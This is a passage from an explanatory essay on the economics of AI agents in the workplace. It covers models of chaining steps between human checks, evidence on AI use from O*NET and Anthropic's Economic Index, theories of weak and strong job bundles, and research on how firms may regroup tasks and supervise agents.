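The firm gives step 2 to AI even though the clerk is better at it. Demirer and colleagues explain this by splitting the time added by lengthening the chain between the added steps. Including step 1 adds 0.8 minutes of checking and saves 25 minutes of work. Including step 2 adds 10.4 minutes, because so many attempts fail, and saves only 6, so taken alone it loses 4.4 minutes. But if the clerk did step 2, AI couldn't do steps 1 and 3 in one chain. She would have to check the amounts before assigning them, which would take her 25 minutes.

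Standard task models assign each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. Demirer and colleagues prove that no matter how large a person's advantage at a step is, the steps on either side can lead the firm to give it to AI. They also prove that if AI becomes more reliable at the step or at its neighbors, the firm never gives the step back to a person. Both proofs hold the rest of the workflow fixed, so they apply to decisions about one step, not to the best plan for a whole job.

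### What it costs to hand work back to a person

Premise 2 of the argument for limited scope is that interdependence makes it harder to delegate part of a job to an agent without checks. The example supports this premise, because AI can't take over only step 1 without a 25-minute check. But the firm can save the most time by delegating more. A person has to check the work whenever AI hands it over, and the firm can avoid that check by letting the AI continue to the next step. Sequential dependence can therefore lead firms to give an agent more steps and let it run longer without checks.

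The time needed depends on whether the person in the middle does a step or only checks one. Keeping the clerk on step 2 takes the firm 20 minutes, since she then has to do step 1 as well. If she only checks the AI's work after step 2, the total rises from 15.6 to 16.7 minutes, so an employer who wanted closer supervision could have it in this case for about one extra minute. The firm in the model still leaves out this check because it assumes the final check catches everything.

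Handing work from one person to another also takes time, because the recipient has to learn what the other did and why. According to Demirer and colleagues, it takes little time at a natural stopping point, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, and much more in the middle of a task. A professor wipes the board even though a lower-paid worker could do it, because finding someone mid-lecture and explaining what to do would take longer than the wiping. AI could speed up hand-offs by writing the summaries that go with them, which is one reason the model makes no firm prediction about whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

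An agent's work is probably easiest to check at the points where one self-contained part of a job ends and the next begins, because a person can judge a finished part more easily than a half-finished one. If so, the distance between those points is a better guide to how long agents will run unchecked than the number of dependencies in the job.

### The same four steps in a different order

Interdependence can also keep AI from being used at all. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has two hard steps and two easy ones. A hard step takes 6 minutes to do by hand and 3.5 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 30 percent of the time. An easy step takes 8 minutes to do by hand and 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 70 percent of the time.

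If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes of human time. An easy step with its own check would take 8.6 minutes, slightly longer than by hand, and every chain includes a hard step that causes too many failures. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, which takes $6/(0.7 \times 0.7)$, or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16 by hand. The job then takes 24.2 minutes, and AI does half the steps. An exposure score that counts the easy steps would be 50 percent in both cases.

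An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, compares two kinds of teaching. A lecturer does background reading, drafts slides and writes examples in one block, which she can hand to AI and check at the end. A tutor does similar work between a student's questions, so there is no block to hand over. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to enter tutoring by doing the whole job, once it is good enough.

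To measure how scattered a job's AI-friendly steps are, the paper defines a fragmentation index. It is the expected cost of a plan made by someone who could foresee which steps AI would get right the first time. The planner would chain each unbroken run of those steps and handle every other step in the cheaper of the two remaining ways. Suppose that every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least one unit by hand. Let $c_i$ be what step $i$ costs by hand or as an AI step with its own check, whichever is less. The index is then

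$$\text{FI} = \sum_{i} c_i\,(1-q_i) + \Big(q_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} (1-q_{i-1})\,q_i\Big)$$

The first sum is the expected cost of the steps where AI would fail. The part in large brackets is the expected number of runs, each of which needs one check. A new run begins wherever AI succeeds at a step after failing at the one before. Only this part depends on the order of the steps, and it is smallest when reliable steps are next to each other. For four steps with success rates of 90, 90, 30 and 30 percent, in that order, it equals 1.23. Alternating the same steps raises it to 1.59, so clustering saves about a third of a check.

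Demirer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the index lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest achievable cost. It is therefore a rough guide, useful for telling a very scattered job from a very clustered one.

Scattered steps keep AI out only until a firm reorders them. MIT Sloan quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the question for a firm is how to "redesign my workflow in such a way that is more AI-friendly". A firm can move the drafting steps of a report next to each other, but a tutor has less room to reorder her work because what she prepares next depends on what the student just said. Work with reciprocal interdependence, in which each step can change the others, will probably stay fragmented longer than work that runs in sequence.

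### Why an agent's scope can change abruptly

Better AI raises every $q_i$. Demirer and colleagues write $q_i = \alpha^{d_i}$, where $\alpha$ is the general quality of AI and $d_i$ is the difficulty of step $i$ for it. They then track two steps as $\alpha$ rises, with the times of steps 2 and 3 in the clerk's job and difficulties of 11 and 1. The table applies their formulas to six values of $\alpha$.

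| AI quality $\alpha$ | AI succeeds at the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | under 1% | no AI | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | under 1% | AI does the easy step, with a check | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI does the easy step, with a check | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step, with a check | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI chains both steps | 7.4 |
| 0.98 | 80% | AI chains both steps | 5.1 |

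An improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 saves the person about half a minute. An improvement half as large, from 0.90 to 0.95, saves her three minutes because the firm switches to a chain at about 0.92. This change is sudden because the firm drops a human step all at once, whereas Gans and Goldfarb's firms change suddenly because workers have more time for the tasks they keep.

When the switch happens, AI still fails at the hard step in nearly six out of ten attempts. The hard step also never goes through a stage in which AI does it and a person checks that step, because doing it by hand is cheaper while AI is poor at it, and a chain is cheaper by the time a separate check would be affordable. A firm that behaved this way would have no period of supervised use in which to learn how the AI goes wrong.

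The formula also implies how long chains become. If all steps are alike, a chain of $k$ steps takes $t^A/(kq^k)$ of human time per step, which is lowest when $k$ is about $1/(1-q)$. That is about 10 steps if AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and about 100 steps at 99 percent. Demirer and colleagues work out a case in which AI succeeds 71 percent of the time and find that chains of three steps take the least human time per step.

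At the best length, the chain succeeds only a little more than a third of the time, however reliable the individual steps are. A firm that followed the formula would respond to better AI by lengthening its chains, so its staff would still reject almost two outputs in three. Real employers would probably use shorter chains, since failed runs also take waiting and computing time, which the model leaves out. Reliability still matters a great deal for scope, because an agent whose error rate per step falls from 10 percent to 1 percent can run about ten times as long between checks.

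The scope of work given to an AI agent can change suddenly even when AI improves gradually. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged AI's performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their occupations. They found that AI's ability is rising steadily across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden surges on a few. In the table, quality also rises smoothly, yet the cheapest arrangement changes twice.

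### Chains in the usage data

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence. They took the first from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure labels, which human raters assigned, and the second from the Economic Index that Anthropic published in 2025, which matches millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. The resulting data covered 872 occupations, in which 44 percent of steps were exposed to AI and 13 percent counted as done with AI.

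Demirer and colleagues' second dataset, the Process Classification Framework of the American Productivity & Quality Center, lists the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order practitioners say they do them. It has 13,482 steps in 525 process groups but no information about AI, so the researchers copied the AI labels from the most similar O\*NET task when the match was close enough. Only 15 percent of the steps had such a match, and the researchers treated the rest as done by hand. By this measure, people use AI for 4 percent of the steps.

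| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random reorderings | 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random reorderings |
| A step next to an AI step is more likely to be an AI step | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 in comparisons within occupation groups or kinds of activity | Too few comparable steps |
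| Jobs with scattered exposed steps use less AI | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

The runs are longer than chance would produce, but they average only 1.45 steps. At least 55 percent of them must therefore contain a single step, so people mostly used AI for one step at a time.

Demirer and colleagues tested the effect of neighboring steps by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. Many occupations prepare environmental reports, for example, but in the usage data AI does this work for atmospheric scientists and not for climate policy analysts. AI did such a task 4 to 6 percentage points more often when it also did the task before or after it, a substantial difference next to an average rate of 13 percent. The effect disappears for tasks two places away, as one would expect if chains are short.

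This result has other possible explanations. Neighboring tasks may be alike in ways that the comparison misses, and a worker who has a chatbot open for one task may keep using it for the next. More importantly for autonomy, the labels do not record whether a person checked the work between two AI steps. When Demirer and colleagues counted only the tasks that people mostly handed over to Claude, the effect shrank to 1 or 2 points in comparisons within groups, often too small to tell from zero. The evidence that AI use clusters is fairly good, but there is little evidence yet that people let AI run through a cluster unchecked. Chatbot conversations are also a poor place to look for long unchecked runs, because a person reads the replies as they arrive.

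The evidence about scattered steps is the least settled. In February, Demirer and colleagues reported that occupations with more scattered exposed steps used significantly less AI. In the October version, this effect no longer appears in the O\*NET data. This is probably because the February test measured scatter over a broad set of exposed steps but adjusted for the number of exposed steps using a narrower set, so the scatter index partly reflected how much of a job AI could do. The October version uses the same set for both.

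The effect does appear in the documented business processes, where the order of the steps is more trustworthy. But its size depends on how similar an O\*NET task had to be before Demirer and colleagues copied its label. Across the eleven cut-offs they tried, the estimate was always negative but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63 standard deviations. None of the three tests can establish cause, as they acknowledge, because nobody varied the order of the work at random.

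The O\*NET results also depend on a language model's guess at the order in which people work. Demirer and colleagues tested the guesses in several ways:

- They reworded the request in ten ways. The resulting orders had an average rank correlation of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and the main findings held.
- They shuffled 345 documented business processes and asked the model to restore them. It put 70 percent of neighboring pairs in the right order, against 50 percent by chance, and restored 24 percent of the processes exactly.
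- They used computer logs of 215,715 real cases, such as loan applications and hospital visits for sepsis. The model put 79 percent of all pairs of activities in the order in which they had happened.
- They dropped tasks that workers rarely do. The runs were still longer than the random average in eleven of twelve such samples, but clearly so in only four.

Most of the model's mistakes on the logs came from misreading labels. In a travel-expenses process, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, when it was the finance system's second-to-last step. The guessed orders are better than chance but far from exact, and the errors would tend to hide a real effect of order. The model could also create a false effect if it placed similar-sounding tasks together. The business processes guard against that because no language model ordered them.

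### What the final check has to catch

The savings from chaining depend on assumptions that suit some work much better than others. The most important is that the person checking the last step notices any mistake from the earlier ones. This is plausible for the clerk, because a wrongly recorded amount would make the totals disagree with the departments' records. It is less plausible for the data scientist, who may not notice a wrong but believable number in a well-written report.

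Suppose the clerk catches nine out of ten wrong summaries. Because the AI gets so many wrong, 22 percent of the summaries she accepts are still wrong. Her time falls from 15.6 minutes to 12 because she sends fewer summaries back. A firm that measures only her time would conclude the process had improved.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. They note that their argument still holds with some extra checking, as long as adding a step to the chain takes less time than doing it separately. The chain saves the clerk only a modest amount of time because she repeats the check about four times. If each check took nine minutes instead of four, the chain would save no time compared with having her do the first two steps by hand.

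Another assumption is that a chain that failed once is as likely as before to succeed on the next try. But an AI that can't read a supplier's handwriting will fail on the same invoice every time. If all failures were of this kind, the clerk's best plan would be to let AI try once and go back to the old way whenever it failed. She would then spend about 30 minutes on average, and the saving over 35.4 minutes would shrink from 20 minutes to 5, though her firm would still use the chain.

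Finally, in the model, a failed attempt wastes only the time that the person spends checking it. That is reasonable for a draft, which she can throw away, but not for a step that changes something outside the workflow. If the AI also paid each invoice as it recorded it, and nothing blocked duplicate payments, it would pay nearly four times for every summary the clerk accepted. The check at the end would find the wrong payments only after the money had gone. If the AI deleted each invoice after reading it, the second attempt would have nothing to read, so the attempts would not be independent. The model's firm has no reason to avoid such chains, because it counts only its workers' time.

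A firm can often restore the assumptions by moving the irreversible step. The AI can prepare the payments and send them only after the clerk has approved the summary, which takes her no extra time because she already checks it. This doesn't work if later steps depend on the result of the action. An agent that has to change a live system to find out whether its repair works can't leave the change until the end. The firm then has to put a person in the middle of the chain, build a copy of the system for the agent to test the repair on, or let the agent make the change unchecked.

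## Jobs as weak and strong bundles of tasks

The clerk in the previous examples recorded the invoices, assigned them to departments and drew up the summary. Her firm could have hired a different person for each step. Its reasons for giving her all three also affect whether it can give one step to an agent and leave her the rest.

### Why one person does several tasks

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because dealing with many separate suppliers is costly, so it is often cheaper to bring the work inside one organisation. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes how Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu apply this reasoning to a single job. Diagnosing a patient, filing the paperwork and reassuring the family take very different skills, but if three specialists did them, each would have to find out what the other two had learned.

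Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that specialists become better at what they do but need more coordination, and that at some point the added coordination outweighs the gains from dividing work more finely. They remark that no historian specialises in just a few years of history. Garicano imagines an expert on 13 May 1775, who would spend the working day consulting the experts on 12 and 14 May.

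In Demirer and colleagues' model of this trade-off, each task $i$ takes time $t_i$ and requires skills that cost $c_i$ per hour. A firm pays for all of a worker's skills during all of the worker's hours, so a job made of tasks 1 and 2 costs $(c_1+c_2)(t_1+t_2)$. Two specialists would cost $c_1t_1+c_2t_2$. The difference, $c_1t_2+c_2t_1$, is what the firm pays for the skills each task requires while the worker does the other task. The firm combines the tasks only if handing work between two people would cost more than that.

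Suppose a hospital needs five hours a day of scan reading, a skill that costs $150 an hour, and three hours of talking to patients and surgeons, a skill that costs $50 an hour. Hand-overs between two people cost $600 a day at first. These figures are all invented.

| | One person does both | Two specialists, with hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| AI cuts reading to one hour | $800 | $900 |
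| AI also cuts the cost of hand-overs to $300 | $800 | $600 |

AI can speed up reading, which makes the broad job cheaper because fewer hours of the other skill are wasted. It can also make hand-overs cheaper, which lowers the cost of the narrow jobs. Whether AI makes jobs broader or narrower depends on which saving is larger.

### A model with two tasks

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) consider a job with two tasks, one of which AI becomes able to do. The firm can keep the job whole and have AI assist the worker with that task, or split the job so that AI does the task alone and a human does the other. A bundle is weak if the task is cheap to split off, in which case AI takes it over and the job narrows. A bundle is strong if splitting costs more than it saves, in which case AI makes the worker better at the job but does not replace her in any part of it.

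A simple comparison shows how the choice works, though it is a simplification and not their own equation. Let $w$ be the worker's hourly wage, $t$ the hours the task takes her unaided, and $a$ the fraction of those hours that remains when AI helps. AI working alone costs $p$, and splitting the task off costs $s$. Ignoring the price of the assisting tool, the firm lets AI work alone when

$$p + s < w\,a\,t$$

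Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour, and AI's help cuts the time she spends on a client's ledger from ten hours a month to two, which cost the firm $120. AI could keep the ledger on its own for $10, but she would then need time to learn what is in it before she could advise the client. If that takes an hour, the total cost is $70, so the firm splits the job and leaves the ledger to AI. If it takes three hours, the total is $190, so the firm keeps the job whole and she does the ledger with AI's help.

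Without AI's help, the accountant's ten hours would cost $600, and even the three-hour version would be worth splitting. Good assistance therefore weakens the case for letting AI work unsupervised, because it already removes most of the cost that full delegation would save. As assistance improves, a bundle can get stronger even if the cost of splitting stays the same, but it gets weaker if that cost falls faster than $a$ does.

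Garicano and colleagues add that, in a weak bundle, AI reduces employment only once demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. Until then, as Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains, cheaper output brings in enough extra customers to keep people busy on the tasks they still do. The agent may be working alone whether or not employment falls.

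### What makes a bundle strong

Tasks may be kept together because nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will need. A call about a billing error can turn into a complaint about how the company treated a dying relative. Garicano reports in Silicon Continent that his co-author Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate work from the routine would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". Hand-overs are also a problem when several actions have to be synchronised, because each hand-over delays all of them.

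Doing one task can also teach a worker things that help with another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. An agent can read the record too, so this is a reason to keep the tasks together only to the extent that the radiologist learned things nobody wrote down. Serôdio adds in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that this knowledge builds up over time, so splitting a job can cost a firm more in five years than it does this month.

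The last reason to keep tasks in one job is that when several people produce something together, it is hard to tell what each contributed, as Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out. If an agent drafts an audit, an accountant signs it and the audit turns out to be wrong, the client wants one party to hold responsible. A firm can avoid a dispute over who is at fault by keeping drafting and signing in one person's job.

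Employers may also split a job because some of its tasks are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who do one task that an employer can measure and another that it can't. If the employer rewards the measured task strongly, the worker neglects the other one, as when a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores stops teaching anything that isn't on the test. The employer can instead pay a flat wage, or put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI agent could fill the job made up of measurable tasks, because the employer can check the work. An agent needs no bonus, but it may also neglect unmeasured tasks, because developers train models on what they can score.

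Some of these causes of strength may last longer than others. AI can probably make it easier to switch and to pass on what somebody has learned, whereas responsibility for an audit depends on law and on what clients accept.

### The autonomy threshold

In June 2026 Garicano, Li and Wu published a book, *Messy Jobs*, that extends the argument to whole careers. Its central idea is the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can do a piece of work alone rather than just help a person do it. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) compares it to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. Better AI makes the worker more productive until it crosses the threshold, when it replaces the worker at that piece of work.

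The threshold rises with a job's "messiness", the book's term for a quality that increases when a job bundles more tasks and depends more on relationships. Garicano sorts jobs into three tiers.

| Tier | What the work consists of | Examples | Garicano's expected share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clean task whose result is easy to verify | Writing a function in a well-specified program, drafting a routine contract clause | A few percent |
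| 2 | Thinking bundled with physical and social tasks | Nurse, store manager, factory manager | Most careers |
| 3 | Authority, initiative and relationships | Entrepreneur, senior manager | At least a tenth |

According to Garicano, AI is already crossing the threshold in the first tier but is still below it for most work in the second. The shares are forecasts of how the economy will settle, not counts of existing jobs. He expects the third tier to last because AI lacks the standing to hold authority, a claim more about institutions than tasks.

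A messy job can still have a low threshold. Coy reports Garicano's example of a front-desk receptionist, who gets a different request from every visitor but may be replaced by a kiosk because most requests take little thought to answer. Messiness protects work only if it is also cognitively hard. Jobs also contain tasks from several tiers. A radiologist reads scans, which Coy puts in the first tier, and signs diagnoses, which he puts in the third. The tiers therefore fit tasks better than whole jobs, and whether AI takes over the first-tier task depends on how strongly the job's tasks are bundled.

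### Five occupations

Radiology is the standard example because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a clear prediction about it in 2016. He said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Ten years later, radiology is one of the highest-paid medical specialties and hospitals are hiring radiologists in record numbers. Garicano argues that this is because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons, train residents and decide hard cases.

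However, demand for scans has grown, and the law requires a licensed person to sign. Either might have kept radiologists employed even if their job were a weak bundle. Their continued employment also does not mean that AI will stay closely supervised. In William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, an interview from July 2026, Garicano suggests that cheap scans might let everyone have a full-body scan each month, with "one radiologist on top of a pyramid of agents". There could then be more radiologists than ever, each looking at only a small fraction of the scans that agents read.

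The head of engineering at a manufacturing plant, who chooses staff, machines and layout together, has perhaps the strongest bundle of the five. An agent could draw ten layouts overnight, but to choose one by itself, it would need to know which workers would resist the change and what her superiors would accept in exchange. People tend to tell her such things in person, if at all. She also can't test one decision at a time, because she can't judge a new layout until the new machines and the people to run them arrive. The example is persuasive, but nobody has published figures on how plants divide such work between managers and agents.

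Travel agents' jobs were partly unbundled because searching flights, comparing hotel prices and issuing tickets were easy to do without an agent. Employment in American travel agencies is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remained moved towards personal itineraries and planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the automation of the weakly bundled part of the job, which left agents with the strongly bundled part.

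A reader of Silicon Continent objects that average pay may have risen only because the lowest-paid travel agents left, so those who stayed might have gained nothing. It is also hard to tell in advance which bundles are strong. In 1995 a travel agent's knowledge of a client's tastes presumably helped with choosing a flight, so the job might have looked like a strong bundle then. If economists call a bundle strong whenever the job survives, the theory can't be disproved. To predict where AI agents will work alone, they have to estimate beforehand how much would be lost by splitting a job's tasks.

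Accounting is a fairer test because it includes both kinds of bundle. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects that their employment will grow 5 percent through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls 6 percent. Both occupations work with the same ledgers, but accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients and bear the legal risk. The difference in growth fits the theory, but these are only projections, and the agency's forecasters may share the theory's assumptions.

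Customer support is the least settled case. The Hangzhou firm kept its people because switching was expensive, but many other companies have accepted the switching and let an agent answer first. Garicano told Mounk in an interview that some support workers lose their jobs and employers rehire some of them for different ones. AI and Reputation's *The body and the skeleton* cites a Careerminds survey of firms that had made AI-related layoffs. About a third had rehired for between a quarter and half of the jobs they cut, and another 35 percent for more than half. The survey covers all kinds of jobs and doesn't establish why firms rehired, but it suggests that some discovered the cost of splitting jobs only after doing it, and that for a while their agents had more scope than the theory would predict.

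### Firms can redraw the job

Firms choose which tasks to combine into a job, and AI changes the cost of combining them differently, so jobs are not fixed before AI arrives, as the discussion so far has assumed. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a labour market in which tasks differ in the expertise they need and the wage for a job depends on its most expert task. Adding an easy task to an expert's job wastes the expert's expensive time, but giving it to somebody else means that one of the two has to reconstruct what the other did. Job boundaries settle where these costs balance.

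An invented example shows how the boundary can move. A senior consultant costs $300 an hour and a junior costs $80. The junior takes five hours to build a financial model, and the senior then needs an hour to understand it.

| | Junior builds, senior picks it up | Senior builds it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $700 | $1,500 |
| AI cuts building to one hour | $380 | $300 |
| AI also cuts the senior's hour of catching up to six minutes | $110 | $300 |

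In the second row, the senior takes over the task, and the junior's job shrinks or disappears. AI has only assisted a person, and the senior's bundle has become stronger. One of Gans's main findings is that a firm can keep a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In the third row, the junior gets the task back because passing on context now takes almost no effort. Gans shows that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing the loss of context.

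Automating a task tends to split the job if the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can use its output. If running the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has, a job in the middle of the hierarchy tends to get wider. This suggests that standard ways of connecting to company software could matter as much as an AI agent's ability. An agent can work apart from the jobholder if it takes requests and returns results in fixed formats, but not if it needs constant explanation.

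Gans also finds that gradual technical change shifts the content of jobs a good deal, while the firm saves very little by making those shifts. Around the lowest-cost boundary between jobs, a small shift in either direction hardly changes the firm's costs. If that is right, a firm loses little by keeping a borderline task with a person, so a modest rule or a cautious manager could decide who does it. This doesn't hold where a standard interface appears or the number of jobs changes, because the reorganisation then happens in one jump.

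Hospitals now face such a choice. Gans writes that if AI reads the images, a hospital can either create one broad role that combines consultation with oversight of the model, or split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the model. If the work is split, the person who checks the AI never meets the patients, and so loses the context that made the radiologist good at reading scans. Under either arrangement, the hospital would report that a human supervises the AI.

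The loss of junior jobs also affects supervision. Garicano says in the William Blair interview that trainees used to do menial work, such as building spreadsheets, in exchange for their training, and that this work now has no value. Firms that stop hiring juniors may have too few people in eight or ten years with enough experience to check an agent's work.

### What the data show so far

The most direct evidence on regrouping tasks comes from OpenAI and Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find job posts that ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, and compared them with all other posts.

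| | AI-related posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks per post | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Share of task pairs that clients rarely requested together before generative AI | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related posts, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients are therefore buying larger projects at nearly the same hourly rates.

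The difference in the number of tasks is small, so the main finding is that the combinations are unusual. Chin and colleagues call a pair uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. In 98.6 percent of the uncommon pairs in AI-related posts, both tasks had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts, so few of the pairs involve new tasks. But some pairs count as uncommon simply because one task was rare, since a task that had appeared in only 250 posts could hardly have shared 200 of them with any particular other task. A second measure compares posts of similar size in the same category and month. Among posts with two or three tasks, the pairs in AI-related posts had been roughly 40 percent less common before generative AI.

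Chin and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that AI caused the regrouping. Clients who want AI work may be more ambitious. The posts also record what clients asked for, not how much of the work AI did or whether anyone checked it.

Their figures on writing are more informative about weak bundles. A blog post is easy to specify and judge, so it should be easy to split off. Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, and writing was much more prominent in ChatGPT use than on Upwork. But a person using ChatGPT reads the reply. Clients may now be drafting their own articles with its help, though the data can't confirm this because they don't follow individual clients. If they are, the freelancer's job has disappeared and the client's job has, in Gans's terms, widened to include the writing, so the work hasn't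 gone to an unsupervised agent.

Evidence from ordinary employment supports the same conclusion. Noahpinion quotes Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), who found that Danish employers adapted to chatbots by reorganising tasks, including new work overseeing AI. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. That period ended before agents were widely used.

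Economists have yet to measure how strong particular bundles are, so calling a particular job a strong bundle is an informed judgement. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model occupations as bundles and find that changes in the mix of tasks have large and very uneven effects on earnings, but they do not estimate the cost of splitting a job. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano said in July 2026 that good research on which bundles will survive was lacking.

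### Where agents would work alone

If the theory is right, agents will work unsupervised where bundles are weak, in work such as issuing tickets, reconciling ledgers, and writing code to a clear specification. Their roles will be narrow, but they may run for a long time between checks, because an employer who can verify the result has little reason to watch the process. Where bundles are strong, agents will assist people who remain responsible for the whole job.

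How much supervision "assisting" involves depends on how the firm arranges it. Markus' Academy describes two arrangements from work by Ide and Talamàs. With "AI below", one expert directs many agents and, at the extreme, runs a one-person company. An expert who spends an eight-hour day directing 40 agents has 12 minutes for each. With "AI above", a less trained worker relies on AI for expertise, as when a nurse uses it to diagnose illnesses she couldn't before. She still formally makes the decision, but if she has no way to judge the diagnosis, the AI has most of the real authority.

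Even an expert who could check the work may choose not to. In the William Blair interview, Garicano describes an analysis that used to take 20 hours and now takes half an hour. The person who receives it doesn't know the reasons behind the answer, and finding them out would take almost as long as doing the analysis by hand. Many people will hand it in without checking it. In the accountant example, the two hours she spends with AI's help are useful as supervision only if she uses them to read the ledger.

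Strong bundles may also lead employers to give agents wider permissions. Context holds such a bundle together, so an assistant is useful only if it can see the emails, the client's history and the half-finished plans. An agent that issues tickets needs access to a booking system and a payment limit, while one that helps the head of engineering may need her correspondence, the personnel files and the suppliers' contracts. If she also lets it send messages, it can do harm before she has read any of them.

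## Management, coordination and authority

Garicano expects people to keep control longest in management, but managers' tasks vary. A head of engineering who chooses staff, machines and layout together also approves taxi receipts. A firm can separate one of her tasks from the rest if someone can write down in advance what a right answer looks like and the information needed is already on file. Approving receipts probably meets both conditions, but the joint decision about staff, machines and layout probably does not.

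| Task | What it depends on | What a firm can split off |
|---|---|---|
| Approving expenses | A written limit and a receipt | Nearly all of it |
| Reporting | Other people's figures, which the report doesn't change | Most of it |
| Scheduling shifts | Availability, rest rules, expected demand | Most of it, until two people want the same day off |
| Hiring | The budget, the planned work and who is already on the team | Advertising and screening, but not the choice |
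| Setting priorities and allocating money | Every department's claim on the same people and cash | The forecasts |
| Settling conflicts | What each side really wants, and how earlier disputes ended | Very little |

Coy gives an extreme case from the bottom of the table. A manager who rebuilds an organisation around a new technology has to change tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines at once, and can't test any of the changes separately.

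Firms already use algorithms for some management tasks that can be separated from the rest of a manager's job. According to Quartz's *The rise of the AI 'algorithmic boss'*, algorithms schedule, rate and route workers in logistics, retail and call centres. Separable tasks can still have serious consequences for workers. Software can rate a call-centre worker without coordinating with anyone, for example, but a low rating can lose her shifts.

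### Broad jobs and local information

Dessein and Santos (2006) explain in *Adaptive Organizations* why the tasks in the bottom half tend to stay with one person. They asked why firms were giving employees broader jobs when computers had made it easier to coordinate specialists. Their answer is that the person doing a task learns things about it that others don't know, and acting on that knowledge disrupts everyone else's plans.

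Suppose a café employs a cook, who decides the menu, and a buyer, who orders ingredients. The cook sees what customers want today, $\theta_1$, and the buyer sees what suppliers have, $\theta_2$. Each makes a main decision, $a_{11}$ or $a_{22}$, that should fit what they see. Each also makes a supporting decision, $a_{12}$ for the cook and $a_{21}$ for the buyer, that should fit the other's main decision. The café's losses are

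$$\phi\left[(a_{11}-\theta_1)^2+(a_{22}-\theta_2)^2\right]+\beta\left[(a_{12}-a_{22})^2+(a_{21}-a_{11})^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the importance of adapting to local conditions and $\beta$ is the importance of fitting together, so $\beta$ measures interdependence. The cook can tell the buyer about a change of menu, but the message gets through only with probability $p$. She therefore changes the menu less than customers would like. In a firm with $n$ tasks, where each job contains $t$ of them, a worker acts on only this share of what she learns:

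$$\frac{\phi}{\phi+\beta(n-t)(1-p)}$$

Putting more tasks into each job raises the share, because a worker who does both tasks needs no message, but people do each task less well when they do many.

The table shows illustrative values calculated from the model for ten tasks, with $\phi = 1$ and $p = 0.5$. The firm would lose 1.00 per task if everyone ignored local conditions.

| Interdependence $\beta$ | Share of local news a one-task worker acts on | Loss with one task per job | Loss with five tasks per job | Gain from broader jobs |
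|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Broader jobs help most at moderate interdependence. When tasks are very interdependent, firms do better to script everyone's work in advance, as on an assembly line. Dessein and Santos also find that somewhat adaptive firms tend to do worse than very rigid or very adaptive ones.

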